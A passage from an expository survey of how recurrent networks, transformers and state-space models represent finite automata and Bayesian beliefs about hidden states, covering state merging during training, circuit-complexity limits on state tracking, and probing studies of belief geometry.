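Ginn and colleagues extracted transducers, which are automata that also produce output, from networks trained to inflect real words. In Akan, the extracted transducer produced the right form for 97.5% of unseen examples, compared with 100% for a transducer written by hand. In Tagalog, the figures were 38.3% and 77.8%. The method did less well at predicting pronunciation from spelling, probably because the sound of a letter can depend on letters that the network has not yet read. The researchers had changed the training to encourage attractors, so their results show more about what networks can be made to learn than about what they learn by default.

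### How states merge during training

Extraction describes a network after training, but it doesn't explain why a continuous network would end up with a finite set of states. Van Rossem and Saxe studied this by extracting an automaton from their parity network after every pass through the training data. They counted two state vectors as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the vectors' standard deviation. The network had 100 units and used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero.

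At first the automaton had few states, because the small initial weights kept all the vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. For strings of up to 10 bits, a full tree has 2,047 states, including one for the empty string. At this stage the network had in effect memorised its training data, and its error on long strings had not improved. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged, every transition led to an existing state, so the automaton was finite, and the error dropped for all string lengths at once. The network could then handle strings of 10,000 bits, because a longer string takes it through the same states again.

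Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging of states by continuity. Suppose two strings should have the same output, but the network gives the correct output only for the first. Because nearby states produce similar outputs, moving the second string's state towards the first's corrects its output. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the error by bringing the two states together, even though nothing in the training rewards having fewer states.

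To make this precise, they model two nearby states as vectors that training can move freely. They also treat the predictions that follow from each state as smooth functions that training can adjust freely. Let D₀ be the initial squared distance between the states and P₀ the initial mean squared difference between their predictions. Let Δ be the mean squared difference between the correct outputs. Both means are taken over the N continuations of the two strings in the training data. The squared distance at the end of training is then:

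D = A/2 + √(A²/4 + kΔ), where A = D₀ − kP₀/D₀

The constant k is N times the speed at which training moves the states, divided by the speed at which it changes the output functions. If any continuation requires different outputs for the two strings, Δ is positive, so D is positive and the states stay apart. If every continuation requires the same outputs, Δ is zero and D is the larger of A and zero.

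The sign of A depends on P₀/D₀, which measures how steeply the predictions change between the two states. Suppose k = 1 and D₀ = 0.01. If P₀ is 0.0004, A is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, and the states merge. If P₀ is 0.00004, A is 0.01 − 0.004 = 0.006, and the states move closer but stop before they meet. This happens because training can remove an unwanted difference in predictions either by moving the states together or by flattening the output function between them. If the function is steep enough, the states meet before it flattens; otherwise it flattens first and the states stop moving.

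The initial weights affect both quantities. With small weights, each step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between two states by some average factor G, which is less than 1. States that follow long strings therefore start out very close together. If m is the length of the shorter string and n the length of the shortest continuation, van Rossem and Saxe estimate that two states with identical futures merge when

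C < N·G^(n − m)

where C is a constant that depends on the network's design. Longer strings, more data and smaller initial weights all make the right-hand side larger.

The experiments agreed with these conditions. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, the two states had identical futures. If pairs had merged at random, about half would have joined an even string to an odd one. Pairs merged only when both strings exceeded a certain length. When the researchers varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, they found a sharp boundary between networks that kept the complete tree and did no better than chance on 100-bit strings, and networks that got all of those strings right. The average distance between states never fell during training, so the merging was not just a result of all the vectors shrinking together.

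The theory also explains why the final automaton has more than two states. The states of short strings start too far apart to merge. Even among long strings, many pairs that require the same output after any continuation stayed separate, perhaps because their states never came close enough to interact. The training strings form about a million pairs with the same parity, and at most about a tenth of these merged. The network needs only enough mergers to make the automaton finite, and the extra states are redundant but harmless.

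The simple version of the theory does not explain why the tree forms first, since it predicts that the states of two strings with identical futures only move closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe extended it to let the two states change at different speeds during training. A longer string passes through the same weights more times, so training moves its state faster. The two states can then separate before they merge. In the experiments, pairs of strings with a larger difference in length were indeed more likely to separate first.

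Parity is a favourable task for this mechanism. The longest training strings have no continuations in the data, so training can compare only their current outputs. In parity, two strings with the same current output also have the same output after any continuation, so merging them is always safe. In a task where a symbol's effect appears only later, two such strings could require different outputs once they are continued. Van Rossem and Saxe got similar results on random automata with up to seven states, and with tanh in place of ReLU. But these tasks are all small and deterministic, and a small transformer showed no such merging in its hidden vectors. The theory covers only pairs of nearby states, and leaves out interactions among larger groups, noise and the effects of a particular network design.

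### Other networks and other kinds of training

Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, proves that a network can add binary numbers of any length, which a test on 10,000 bits can't show. The network reads one digit of each number at a time, starting with the lowest, and only has to remember whether to carry a 1. Anselmi trained tanh networks whose state is just two numbers, in some cases on only the 16 sums of the numbers 0 to 3. He then simplified some of the trained weights by hand and proved that the resulting network never makes an error. It meets the conditions from the first section for behaving as an automaton. There is also a gap between the regions, and every input sends each region strictly inside the next one, so small changes to the weights don't cause errors. The training used a special error function designed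 to produce this result, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would.

Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, found networks that had learned an automaton but behaved on long sequences as if they hadn't. In these linear recurrent networks, each token multiplies the state by a matrix that preserves its length and then adds a vector. Howe trained them on sequences of 32 tokens. Their accuracy was perfect at that length, but at position 512 it was no better than chance, which is 50% on parity and 20% on a task that tracks one of five objects as they are shuffled. Networks trained without the added vector were 100% accurate at position 512 on both tasks.

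Howe then took the networks that had failed and set the added vector to zero, without retraining them. In versions with the minimum number of adjustable reflections per token, this restored correct behaviour on long sequences in 18 of 20 networks across four tasks. The multiplications had already implemented the right automaton, but the added vectors had hidden it by making the state drift. Even when networks started from a perfect hand-built solution, the added vector grew from zero during training, and accuracy at position 512 fell to 50% on parity and 23% on the shuffling task. The repair didn't work for most networks on counting modulo 3, which drifted even without the added vector.

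The training signal also matters. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) examined recurrent networks that learned from rewards by trial and error, in tasks governed by a hidden automaton. On 153 random automata, the networks failed to track the state more often when every symbol permuted the states, as in parity. The same kind of network could represent those states when trained on them directly. In parity, a single random bit makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the previous state, so a later reward may carry little information about an earlier state.

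## Can a transformer, which reads all tokens in parallel, simulate an automaton?

A finite automaton takes one step per token, and each step depends on the result of the one before. A 30-layer transformer that simulated one step per layer could handle only 30 tokens. Transformers trained on automata often give the right state for sequences several times longer than their number of layers, so they must compute it some other way.

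Researchers study this conflict through state tracking, which means computing the current state of a situation after each update in a sequence. In their standard task, five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and each token swaps the objects in two positions. An automaton for this task has 120 states, one for each possible order.

### Eight swaps, in eight steps or three rounds

The automaton's method is to apply the swaps one at a time, starting from ABCDE:

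| Step | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | BCAED |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | ECABD |
| 5 | 3 and 5 | ECDBA |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | EBDCA |
| 7 | 1 and 3 | DBECA |
| 8 | 4 and 5 | DBEAC |

A faster method combines the swaps with each other before applying them to the objects. Two swaps in a row make a shuffle, which five numbers can describe. Swaps 1 and 2 together make 23145: position 1 receives what was in position 2, position 2 what was in position 3, and position 3 what was in position 1, while positions 4 and 5 keep their contents. The four pairs of swaps don't depend on each other, so a parallel machine can combine them all at once. It then combines the results in pairs:

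| Round | Combined shuffles |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: 23145; swaps 3–4: 52314; swaps 5–6: 14523; swaps 7–8: 32154 |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: 53124; swaps 5–8: 54132 |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: 42513 |

In round 3, the list 54132 gives the positions of the entries to take from 53124. The fifth, fourth, first, third and second entries are 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3, so the combined list is 42513. Applying it to ABCDE gives DBEAC, the same order as before.

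This procedure is an associative scan. It works because composition is associative, so the swaps can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. To get the arrangement after every swap, each position combines its own result with the one stored one place back, then two places back, then four, and so on. In a transformer, an attention head can fetch the earlier result and the feedforward network can combine the two. The method works for any finite automaton if each list gives the final state for every possible starting state. The intermediate vectors then represent functions from states to states rather than single states.

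### Shortcuts and the algebra of the automaton

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a network a shortcut if it reproduces an automaton's states exactly and its number of layers grows more slowly than the sequence length. They concentrate on networks of moderate width, since a wide enough network could memorise every sequence. Using the scan, they prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Many automata have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow at all.

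Parity is the simplest case. An attention head that weights all earlier tokens equally computes the fraction that are ones. This fraction and the position determine the number of ones, and the feedforward network looks up whether that number is odd. One layer is enough, but its feedforward network has to grow with the sequence length because it stores a table of which counts are odd. The two-layer minimum from the first section applies to networks of fixed size.

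Another shortcut tracks an agent that moves left or right along a row of cells and stays where it is when it hits a wall. A transformer can work out the agent's cell by using attention to find the last time the agent was at a wall, then adding up the moves since then. Adding up all the moves can give the wrong cell, because moves into a wall have no effect. Two layers are enough, and Liu and colleagues found attention heads in a trained transformer that picked out the most recent wall.

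Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published a theorem in 1965 showing that any finite automaton can be broken into simple components, each of which reads the input and the states of the components before it. Automata in a class called solvable need only two kinds of component, memory cells that hold the last value written and counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps. A transformer can compute either kind in one layer, so the depth it needs to simulate a solvable automaton depends on the automaton and not on the length of the sequence.

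Shuffles of three objects are solvable even though the order in which they are applied matters. Every such shuffle is a rotation by zero, one or two places, sometimes combined with a flip that reverses the row. The first component counts flips modulo 2. The second adds up the rotations modulo 3, counting each one forwards or backwards according to the first component, because a flip reverses the direction of the other shuffles' rotations. Four objects need one more stage. The method fails for five objects because no arrangement of counters can reproduce A₅, the group of 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce.

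### Why five objects are the hard case

Complexity theory describes the difference using circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length, but each gate can read any number of inputs and test whether at least k of them are on. In the class NC¹, each gate reads at most two inputs, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC¹ contains every problem in TC⁰, and most researchers believe it is larger, but nobody has proved this.

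A transformer resembles a TC⁰ circuit because its depth is fixed and attention can count over all positions at once. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the number of bits per activation grows no faster than the logarithm of the sequence length.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing shuffles of five objects is NC¹-complete, which means that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into it. In a simplified version of his construction, a particular shuffle represents "true" and doing nothing represents "false". When X is true, it rotates the objects in positions 1, 2 and 3, and when Y is true, it rotates those in positions 3, 4 and 5. Doing X, doing Y, undoing X and then undoing Y computes "X and Y". If either value is false, the remaining moves cancel and every object returns to its place. If both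 are true, the result is a rotation of the objects in positions 2, 3 and 5. Because this is again a rotation of three objects, it can serve as an input to another gate, and gates can be nested to any depth. With three or four objects, the moves always cancel after at most three levels of nesting.

If a fixed-depth transformer could track five objects through sequences of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class. Liu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for every non-solvable automaton. The limit depends on the unproven conjecture that the two classes differ, and it doesn't apply to sequences of bounded length.

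### What extra depth adds

The logarithmic-depth construction of Liu and colleagues needs different weights for each sequence length and leaves out residual connections. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes both restrictions. Its transformer can recognise any regular language at any length with one set of weights, by repeating a block of eight layers about log₂ n times on a sequence of n tokens. If the layers may differ, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, so 32 layers can handle at least 64 tokens and 80 layers at least 262,144.

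Merrill and Sabharwal then trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles from A₅, with up to 1,024 tokens each. They recorded the furthest position at which accuracy was at least 95%. Doubling that position took about 4.8 more layers, close to the theoretical 4. On the fitted line, 6 layers handle about 23 tokens and 24 layers about 310. Width helped much less. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven tokens.

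Training can also find shortcuts for many other automata. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. But training was unstable, and the solutions were brittle. When transformers were trained on parity using sequences that averaged equal numbers of ones and zeros, they lost accuracy when that proportion changed, and they did worse on sequences with an unusual number of ones. A recurrent network did not show these drops in accuracy. The two-state parity automaton does not explain the errors, because it never represents the total number of ones. A network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the total is odd or even would fail on totals it had rarely seen in training.

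### What language models learn when they track shuffles

Li, Guo and Andreas tested which method language models learn in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles for three objects and another million for five. They trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, mostly a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters, to output the objects' order after every shuffle. They set aside a tenth of the data for analysis.

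The researchers compared four possible algorithms. One uses the parity of a shuffle, which is whether producing it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Finding the parity of a whole sequence of shuffles is the same task as bit parity, with each odd shuffle counting as a 1. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders.

| Algorithm | What probes should find at deeper layers | Where information about the first shuffle should be, on its way to the last token |
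| --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step | The correct order for one more token per layer | One position further along after each layer |
| Fully parallel | The correct order for all tokens after a fixed number of layers | At the last token after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative scan | The correct order for twice as many tokens per layer | Twice as far along after each layer |
| Parity, then scan | Parity for all tokens early on, and the exact order as in the scan | Parity at the last token early on, and the rest as in the scan |

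To trace this information, Li and colleagues ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They repeated the second run, replacing the activations of the first t tokens at one layer with those from the first run. If the answer changed to that of the first run, the replaced activations contained the information the last token would use. In the eight-swap example, the scan moves this information to position 2 in round 1 and to position 4 in round 2. Replacing only positions 1 to 3 after round 2 should therefore have no effect, while replacing positions 1 to 4 should change the answer completely.

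Most of the trained models showed the doubling pattern in both tests, but they fell into two groups. In one group, probes could read parity from the activations only at the final layer or not at all. In the other, probes could read it from early layers, where a probe for the exact order of three objects gave the right answer a probability of about one third, as expected if parity had narrowed the six possible orders to three.

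The interventions separated the same two groups. In the second group, the doubling pattern appeared when the two sequences ended in orders of equal parity. When the parities differed, replacing the earlier tokens after about layers 3 to 5 no longer fully changed the answer, because the last token had already received the parity. The model then combined the parity from one run with the remaining information from the other. These models also had early attention heads that attended mainly to odd shuffles. For three objects, the clearest of these heads gave odd shuffles more attention at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in a model that used only the scan.

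Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. Being first taught to predict parity led a model to the parity method, while pretraining on artificial documents with recurring topics led it to the plain scan. Models that learned the plain scan generally worked on longer sequences. The other models still got parity right at lengths where they got the exact order wrong.

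Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. They also found no evidence of the fully parallel method, even for three objects, where a constant number of layers would be enough. They caution that their tests can rule out algorithms but can't prove that a network uses a particular one. Training also gave the models the correct order after every token, which ordinary text does not, so models may track state differently when they read a story or a program.

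Even so, the results explain why automaton states are hard to find in a transformer. The middle layers combine stretches of the input, and a stretch that doesn't begin at the first token corresponds to a change of state, not to a state. This fits Van Rossem and Saxe's finding that the hidden vectors in a small transformer didn't merge as those in a recurrent network did.

### Linear recurrent models

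A recurrent network avoids the depth limit but is slow to train, because each state has to wait for the one before. State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, were an attempt to avoid this delay. They update their state linearly:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Composing two such updates gives another update of the same form, so an associative scan can compute all the states in parallel. Because these models carry a state from token to token, researchers expected them to track state as well as older recurrent networks do.

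*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, are limited to TC⁰. S4 is limited because it uses the same matrix A for every token. Mamba's matrix depends on the token but is diagonal, so it only multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. The order of these multiplications, unlike the order of shuffles, doesn't affect the result. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to much higher numerical precision.

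Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained networks on three groups with 60 elements each: counting modulo 60, a solvable group in which the order of multiplication matters, and A₅. A simple recurrent network learned all three with one layer. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences in the last two groups, although constant-depth circuits exist for the solvable one. So when a network needs more depth on longer sequences, it may have reached a theoretical limit, or training may have missed a shallower solution.

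Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, determined exactly what diagonal models can express. With k layers, they can track a group only if it breaks down into k stages within which order doesn't matter. Tracking shuffles of three objects therefore takes two layers and shuffles of four take three, but no number of layers is enough for five. In practice, multi-layer models often failed to learn even groups they could express.

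A model can escape the limit if its matrix depends on the token and is not diagonal. DeltaNet, a recurrent design, uses the matrix I − βkkᵀ, computing the unit vector k and the number β from the token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example k = (1, −1)/√2. If β = 1, the matrix replaces both numbers in the state with their average, losing the difference between them. If β = 2, it swaps them. The original design kept β between 0 and 1, so it could average but not swap. Raising the maximum to 2 allows negative eigenvalues, so the matrix can reverse the sign of some directions in the state. This makes it possible to simulate any finite automaton.

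Merrill, Li and colleagues tested this change on short programs that reassign five variables. With negative eigenvalues, the recurrent model was almost always right. Without them, its accuracy after 128 updates was 22%, compared with about 20% for guessing. But any recurrent model has a state of fixed size, and these models did badly when they had to look up one bit in a long list, which a transformer does easily. Hybrid models with both recurrent and transformer layers managed both tasks, as well as a combined task in which the program shuffles several pointers and then uses one to look up a bit.

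Other designs reach the same goal. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) uses sparse matrices, because unrestricted ones take too much computation and memory. *Yggdrasil* (2026) stores a bank of transitions and selects one in each layer. All linear recurrent networks remain highly parallelizable. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that logarithmic-depth circuits with arithmetic gates can simulate them all.

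*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) uses the Krohn–Rhodes components to sort tasks into four levels and introduces StateBench, a benchmark with problems at each level. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. The recurrent models were versions of Gated DeltaNet, which adds a gradual decay to DeltaNet's state.

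| Type of update | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set a variable once | Accuracy fell on longer sequences | Correct at all lengths |
| Overwrite a variable with a new value | Accuracy fell on longer sequences | Correct at all lengths |
| Add a number to a variable | Accuracy fell on longer sequences | Correct at all lengths |
| Swap two variables | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Learned; with negative eigenvalues, correct up to about ten times the training length |

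Unexpectedly, Gated DeltaNet also solved the addition tasks without negative eigenvalues, although an earlier proof had shown that such networks cannot compute parity. That proof assumed exact arithmetic, and the researchers built a network that computes parity by exploiting rounding.

Models without special training did worse. Two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters, a transformer and a hybrid, scored no better than chance on swaps. Four models from leading companies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on setting and overwriting variables, but their scores on additions and swaps fell to chance when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

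### Writing the state down

A transformer can also get around the depth limit by writing out its intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the number of successive computations grows with the length of the text. For the shell game, it could write out the eight-step table row by row. Each row requires only the previous order and the next swap, and a few layers can combine these. The text then holds the automaton's state, and the network only has to compute each transition.

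Liu and colleagues trained transformers to work in this way and made attention favour recent tokens. On parity and matching brackets, these transformers stayed accurate at lengths where the shortcut solutions failed. *Indexing* (2026) cites several proofs that transformers which generate tokens step by step can in principle simulate any computation, not only finite automata.

The text has to be long enough, though. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Repeating layers that many times is enough to simulate any finite automaton, so by this measure adding depth is more efficient than adding text. Writing the state after every update also takes thousands of steps for thousands of swaps, and one wrong entry can make all the later ones wrong. So a transformer that can simulate an automaton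 in principle may still not track its state reliably over long inputs.

### Is a parallel program the better model?

Some researchers think the natural model of a transformer is a parallel program. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, proposed a programming language for transformers called RASP. Its programs operate on whole sequences, with no loop that passes through the tokens one by one. A "select" operation marks which positions each position reads, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values at those positions. Together they correspond to an attention head. All other operations work on each position separately, as a feedforward network does.

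A RASP program for parity selects all positions up to the current one, averages their bits, multiplies the average by the position number to count the 1s, and checks whether the count is odd. On 1101, the averages are 1, 1, ⅔ and ¾, so the counts are 1, 2, 2 and 3, which are odd, even, even and odd. The two-state automaton gives the same answers, but no part of the program switches between two states.

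Tasks also rank differently by difficulty in RASP. In the first section's ordering by memory, reversing a string requires a stack, so it is harder than any finite-automaton task. In RASP it takes a single selection, because each position can read the token at the mirrored position directly. Tracking five objects requires only a finite automaton, but no RASP program with a fixed number of selections can do it for inputs of every length, assuming that numbers have realistic precision and that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

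The original RASP language allows any calculation at a single position, including testing whether a number is odd. This makes some tasks look too easy, such as parity, because transformers often fail to learn it in a form that works on longer strings. Later versions are more restrictive. Boolean RASP uses only true and false values and recognises exactly the languages of automata that need memory cells but no modular counters. C-RASP can count and compare counts, so it can check whether a string has as many ones as zeros, which no finite automaton can do. But it can't compute parity, which makes it a better match for trained transformers. Researchers use it to predict which tasks transformers will generalise to longer inputs.

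*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) compares transformers to a network of computers that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds, where layers correspond to rounds. The comparison suggests that transformers need logarithmic depth for some tasks, such as determining whether two points in a graph are connected.

The parallel view, unlike the automaton view, explains why longer sequences need more layers, why rare counts cause errors, and why information moves twice as far with each layer. But it doesn't single out one class of programs. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, one idealised transformer with fixed precision can handle only variables that are set once, while another, with more precision and a different form of attention, can handle every solvable automaton. The parallel view also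 doesn't determine which program training will find. Li and colleagues' models learned a logarithmic scan for three objects even though a constant-depth program was available.

The scan is a parallel program that combines the automaton's transitions, and the automaton's algebra determines whether a shallower program exists. For a single pass through the layers, the parallel program better describes how the computation proceeds. When a transformer writes down the state after each update, the automaton describes the procedure as well as the result.

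## Do networks trained to predict hold Bayesian beliefs about hidden states?

In parity and in the shuffling of five objects, the input determines the state exactly. Mess3, by contrast, is a source that has hidden states and emits its tokens partly at random, and even an ideal observer never becomes certain of its current state. The observer can carry forward at most a belief about that state. Mathematically, recurrent networks and transformers differ in whether they must hold such beliefs to predict well. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks do hold them.

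### What perfect prediction requires of a recurrent network

Suppose a recurrent network gives the correct next-token probabilities after every possible history. Its predictions then also determine the probability of any longer continuation. If w is the history, the probability that x, y and z come next is

P(xyz | w) = P(x | w) · P(y | wx) · P(z | wxy)

Suppose two histories leave the network in the same state. If the same tokens then follow both, its states and predictions stay equal at every later step, so it gives every continuation the same probability after either history. Since its predictions are correct, these are the true probabilities. Histories that differ in the probability of any continuation must therefore leave the network in different states, even when they give the same odds for the next token.

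The general theorems in *Computational Mechanics* show that no summary of the past predicts better than the causal state. They also show that any summary that predicts the whole future equally well, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic, must distinguish all the pasts that the causal states distinguish, except perhaps some that have zero probability. It may also keep distinctions that make no difference to the future, as the early Elman networks did when their states recorded the route to each node of a grammar.

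Real networks only come close to perfect prediction, and they lose very little accuracy by merging beliefs that imply almost the same future. The theorems also don't determine how a network arranges its states. It could give each belief its own state and scatter these states at random. If a linear map can recover the belief geometry from the activations, training has produced an arrangement that the theorems don't require.

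### Why the argument does not bind a transformer

The random-random-XOR process (RRXOR) shows how the argument can fail to apply to a transformer. It is Elman's pattern of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose a network has inferred its position in the pattern and has just read the first random bit. If the bit was 0, the next two bits will be 00 or 11. If it was 1, they will be 01 or 10. Either way, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A recurrent network has to carry the first bit forward to predict the third. In a transformer, the final-layer vector at this position only has to produce the even odds for the next bit, and no later position reads that vector. It can therefore omit the first bit, because attention at the next position can fetch that bit from a lower layer.

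*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) calls a vector a belief state if it is enough to generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. The paper proves that, for some sources, a transformer can predict every next token perfectly even though the vector it passes to its output layer is not a belief state. Training the network to forecast several future tokens separately doesn't guarantee a belief state either. In the RRXOR example, every later bit has even odds when taken alone, so separate forecasts don't require the vector to record the first bit, which affects only whether the next two match.

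The final vector does have to meet a weaker requirement, which *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) calls predictive sufficiency. Given the vector, the full context must add nothing to the forecast of the next token. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, get a stronger guarantee by changing the training. Their transformer learns to predict the next token as usual, while a small second network learns to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. If both predictions are perfect, the final vector must be a belief state, because one can generate the future from it by alternately drawing a token and updating the vector. Hu and colleagues obtain the same guarantee by adding an encoder that reads the sequence backwards from its end.

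Ordinary transformers have no such guarantee. But Simplex, the research group where Adam Shai and Paul Riechers work, argues that any system trained to predict the next token should maintain beliefs about the source's hidden states. Shai and colleagues proposed that a transformer's layers at each position together contain all the information about the past that helps predict the future, even if the final layer alone does not.

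### The fractal in the residual stream

In 2024, Shai and colleagues tested this idea on Mess3. Their transformer had four layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They trained it on a million batches of 64 sequences, each ten tokens long, without giving it the hidden states or the beliefs.

A window of ten tokens allows 88,572 histories, counting the shorter ones. The researchers recorded the final-layer vector for every history and fitted a linear map from these vectors to the ideal beliefs. The plotted results showed the fractal in fine detail. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability.

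Three controls address the worry that the method itself produced the picture:

- **Training time.** The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved. The design of the network alone therefore doesn't explain the result.
- **Held-out histories.** The researchers fitted the map on a random 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, repeating this 1,000 times. The error was about the same. The map has only 195 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise so many points.
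- **Shuffled beliefs.** When they paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, the best linear map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. A linear map can't draw a fractal from just any cloud of vectors.

The held-out control tests the probe but not the network, which trained on 64 million sequences, enough to include each possible one about a thousand times on average. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the network would hold the right belief after a history that wasn't in its training data. Shai and colleagues also concede that they looked for the beliefs but didn't test the updating, so they couldn't say whether the network contains a mechanism that carries out Bayes' rule.

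Mess3 has another limitation as a test, because its beliefs and its next-token probabilities carry the same information. Adding up the rows of the matrix for A shows that the next token is A with probability 0.7725 from state 1 and 0.11375 from either of the other states. If η₁ is the belief in state 1, then

P(next token is A) = 0.11375 + 0.65875 η₁

The same formula holds for B with state 2 and C with state 3, so the ideal next-token forecasts form the same fractal at a smaller scale. A transformer's output layer computes the logarithms of these probabilities linearly, so training didn't have to produce a linear code for the probabilities themselves. But a network that stored only an accurate forecast of the next token could also have passed the test.

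### A hundred times more training

Farrugia-Roberts, working outside Simplex, repeated the Mess3 experiment in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), training sixteen transformers for 10 million steps each, ten times as many as in the original. Farrugia-Roberts tracked two errors during training, which were how far the transformers' predictions fell short of the ideal observer's and how inaccurately a linear probe recovered the beliefs. Both fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, so multiplying the number of steps by a fixed factor divided each error by a roughly fixed factor.

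In one transformer trained for 100 million steps, the belief error fell for about the first 30 million steps, then rose and began to level off. If the network had been converging on the exact Bayesian beliefs, the error should have kept falling.

Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging on something close to those beliefs, since a transformer of finite size can't compute them exactly. Imagine a point that starts at 0 on a line and slowly approaches 1, while the ideal position is 0.95. Its distance from the ideal shrinks until it passes 0.95, then grows towards 0.05. In the full model, the squared distance between the network's code and its eventual code is An^(−E) after n steps, where A and E are positive constants. If u is the displacement from the eventual code to the current one, and δ the displacement from the eventual code to the ideal one, the squared error against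 the ideal is

An^(−E) − 2u·δ + |δ|²

Early in training, the first term dominates and the error follows a power law. Late in training, only |δ|² remains, so the error levels off. In between, the middle term can make the error dip if the network passes close to the ideal code.

Farrugia-Roberts worked out this model after seeing the error turn, then used it to predict the levelling-off before it happened. But a simplified version of the model failed to fit the measured curve, and the turn comes from a single run. The two errors also fell together, but this correlation doesn't show that better beliefs caused the better predictions.

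### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

Researchers can use RRXOR to distinguish a network's beliefs about hidden states from its next-token forecasts. RRXOR has five hidden states: the start of a triple, two for a first bit of 0 or 1, and two for a third bit that is about to be 0 or 1. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the pattern can pass through 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next bit.

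Shai and colleagues trained a transformer of the same design on this source. This time, a linear map could not recover the beliefs well from any single layer, including the final one, but it could recover them from the vectors of all the layers joined end to end. The failure at the final layer fits the argument about rereading, since that layer needs only the odds for the next bit. The theory allows the beliefs to be spread over several layers but doesn't predict how they will be distributed.

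To check that the map was picking up more than next-token forecasts, the researchers measured the distance between each pair of recovered beliefs. These distances closely matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched those between the next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). In Mess3, both comparisons gave a close match, as expected from the formula above.

The comparison favours beliefs because the researchers had fitted the map to them. It is still informative, since no map could have recovered the 36 beliefs from activations that contained only next-token forecasts. But this fit was much more flexible than the one for Mess3, because the four layers together supply 256 numbers and a ten-token window allows fewer than 1,300 RRXOR histories. Shai and colleagues describe held-out and shuffled controls only for Mess3. Their RRXOR result is therefore stronger evidence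 that the layers together distinguish the beliefs than that they reproduce the exact geometry.

Good prediction doesn't require a linear code. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand in 2024, that predicts RRXOR perfectly but doesn't represent the belief geometry linearly. The linear code in trained networks therefore comes from training, and a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a network fails to track the source.

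### Beliefs that are not probabilities

The smallest model of a source may be a generalised HMM, whose beliefs need not be probabilities. To see whether networks learn such beliefs, Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three types of recurrent network on several sources that no finite HMM can generate.

One of them, the Bloch Walk, emits the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its belief is a point in a disc, with a horizontal coordinate x and a vertical coordinate z. With the settings used in the experiments, the probabilities of the next token are:

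| Next token | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 + 0.069z |
| 1 | 0.25 − 0.069z |
| 2 | 0.25 + 0.069x |
| 3 | 0.25 − 0.069x |

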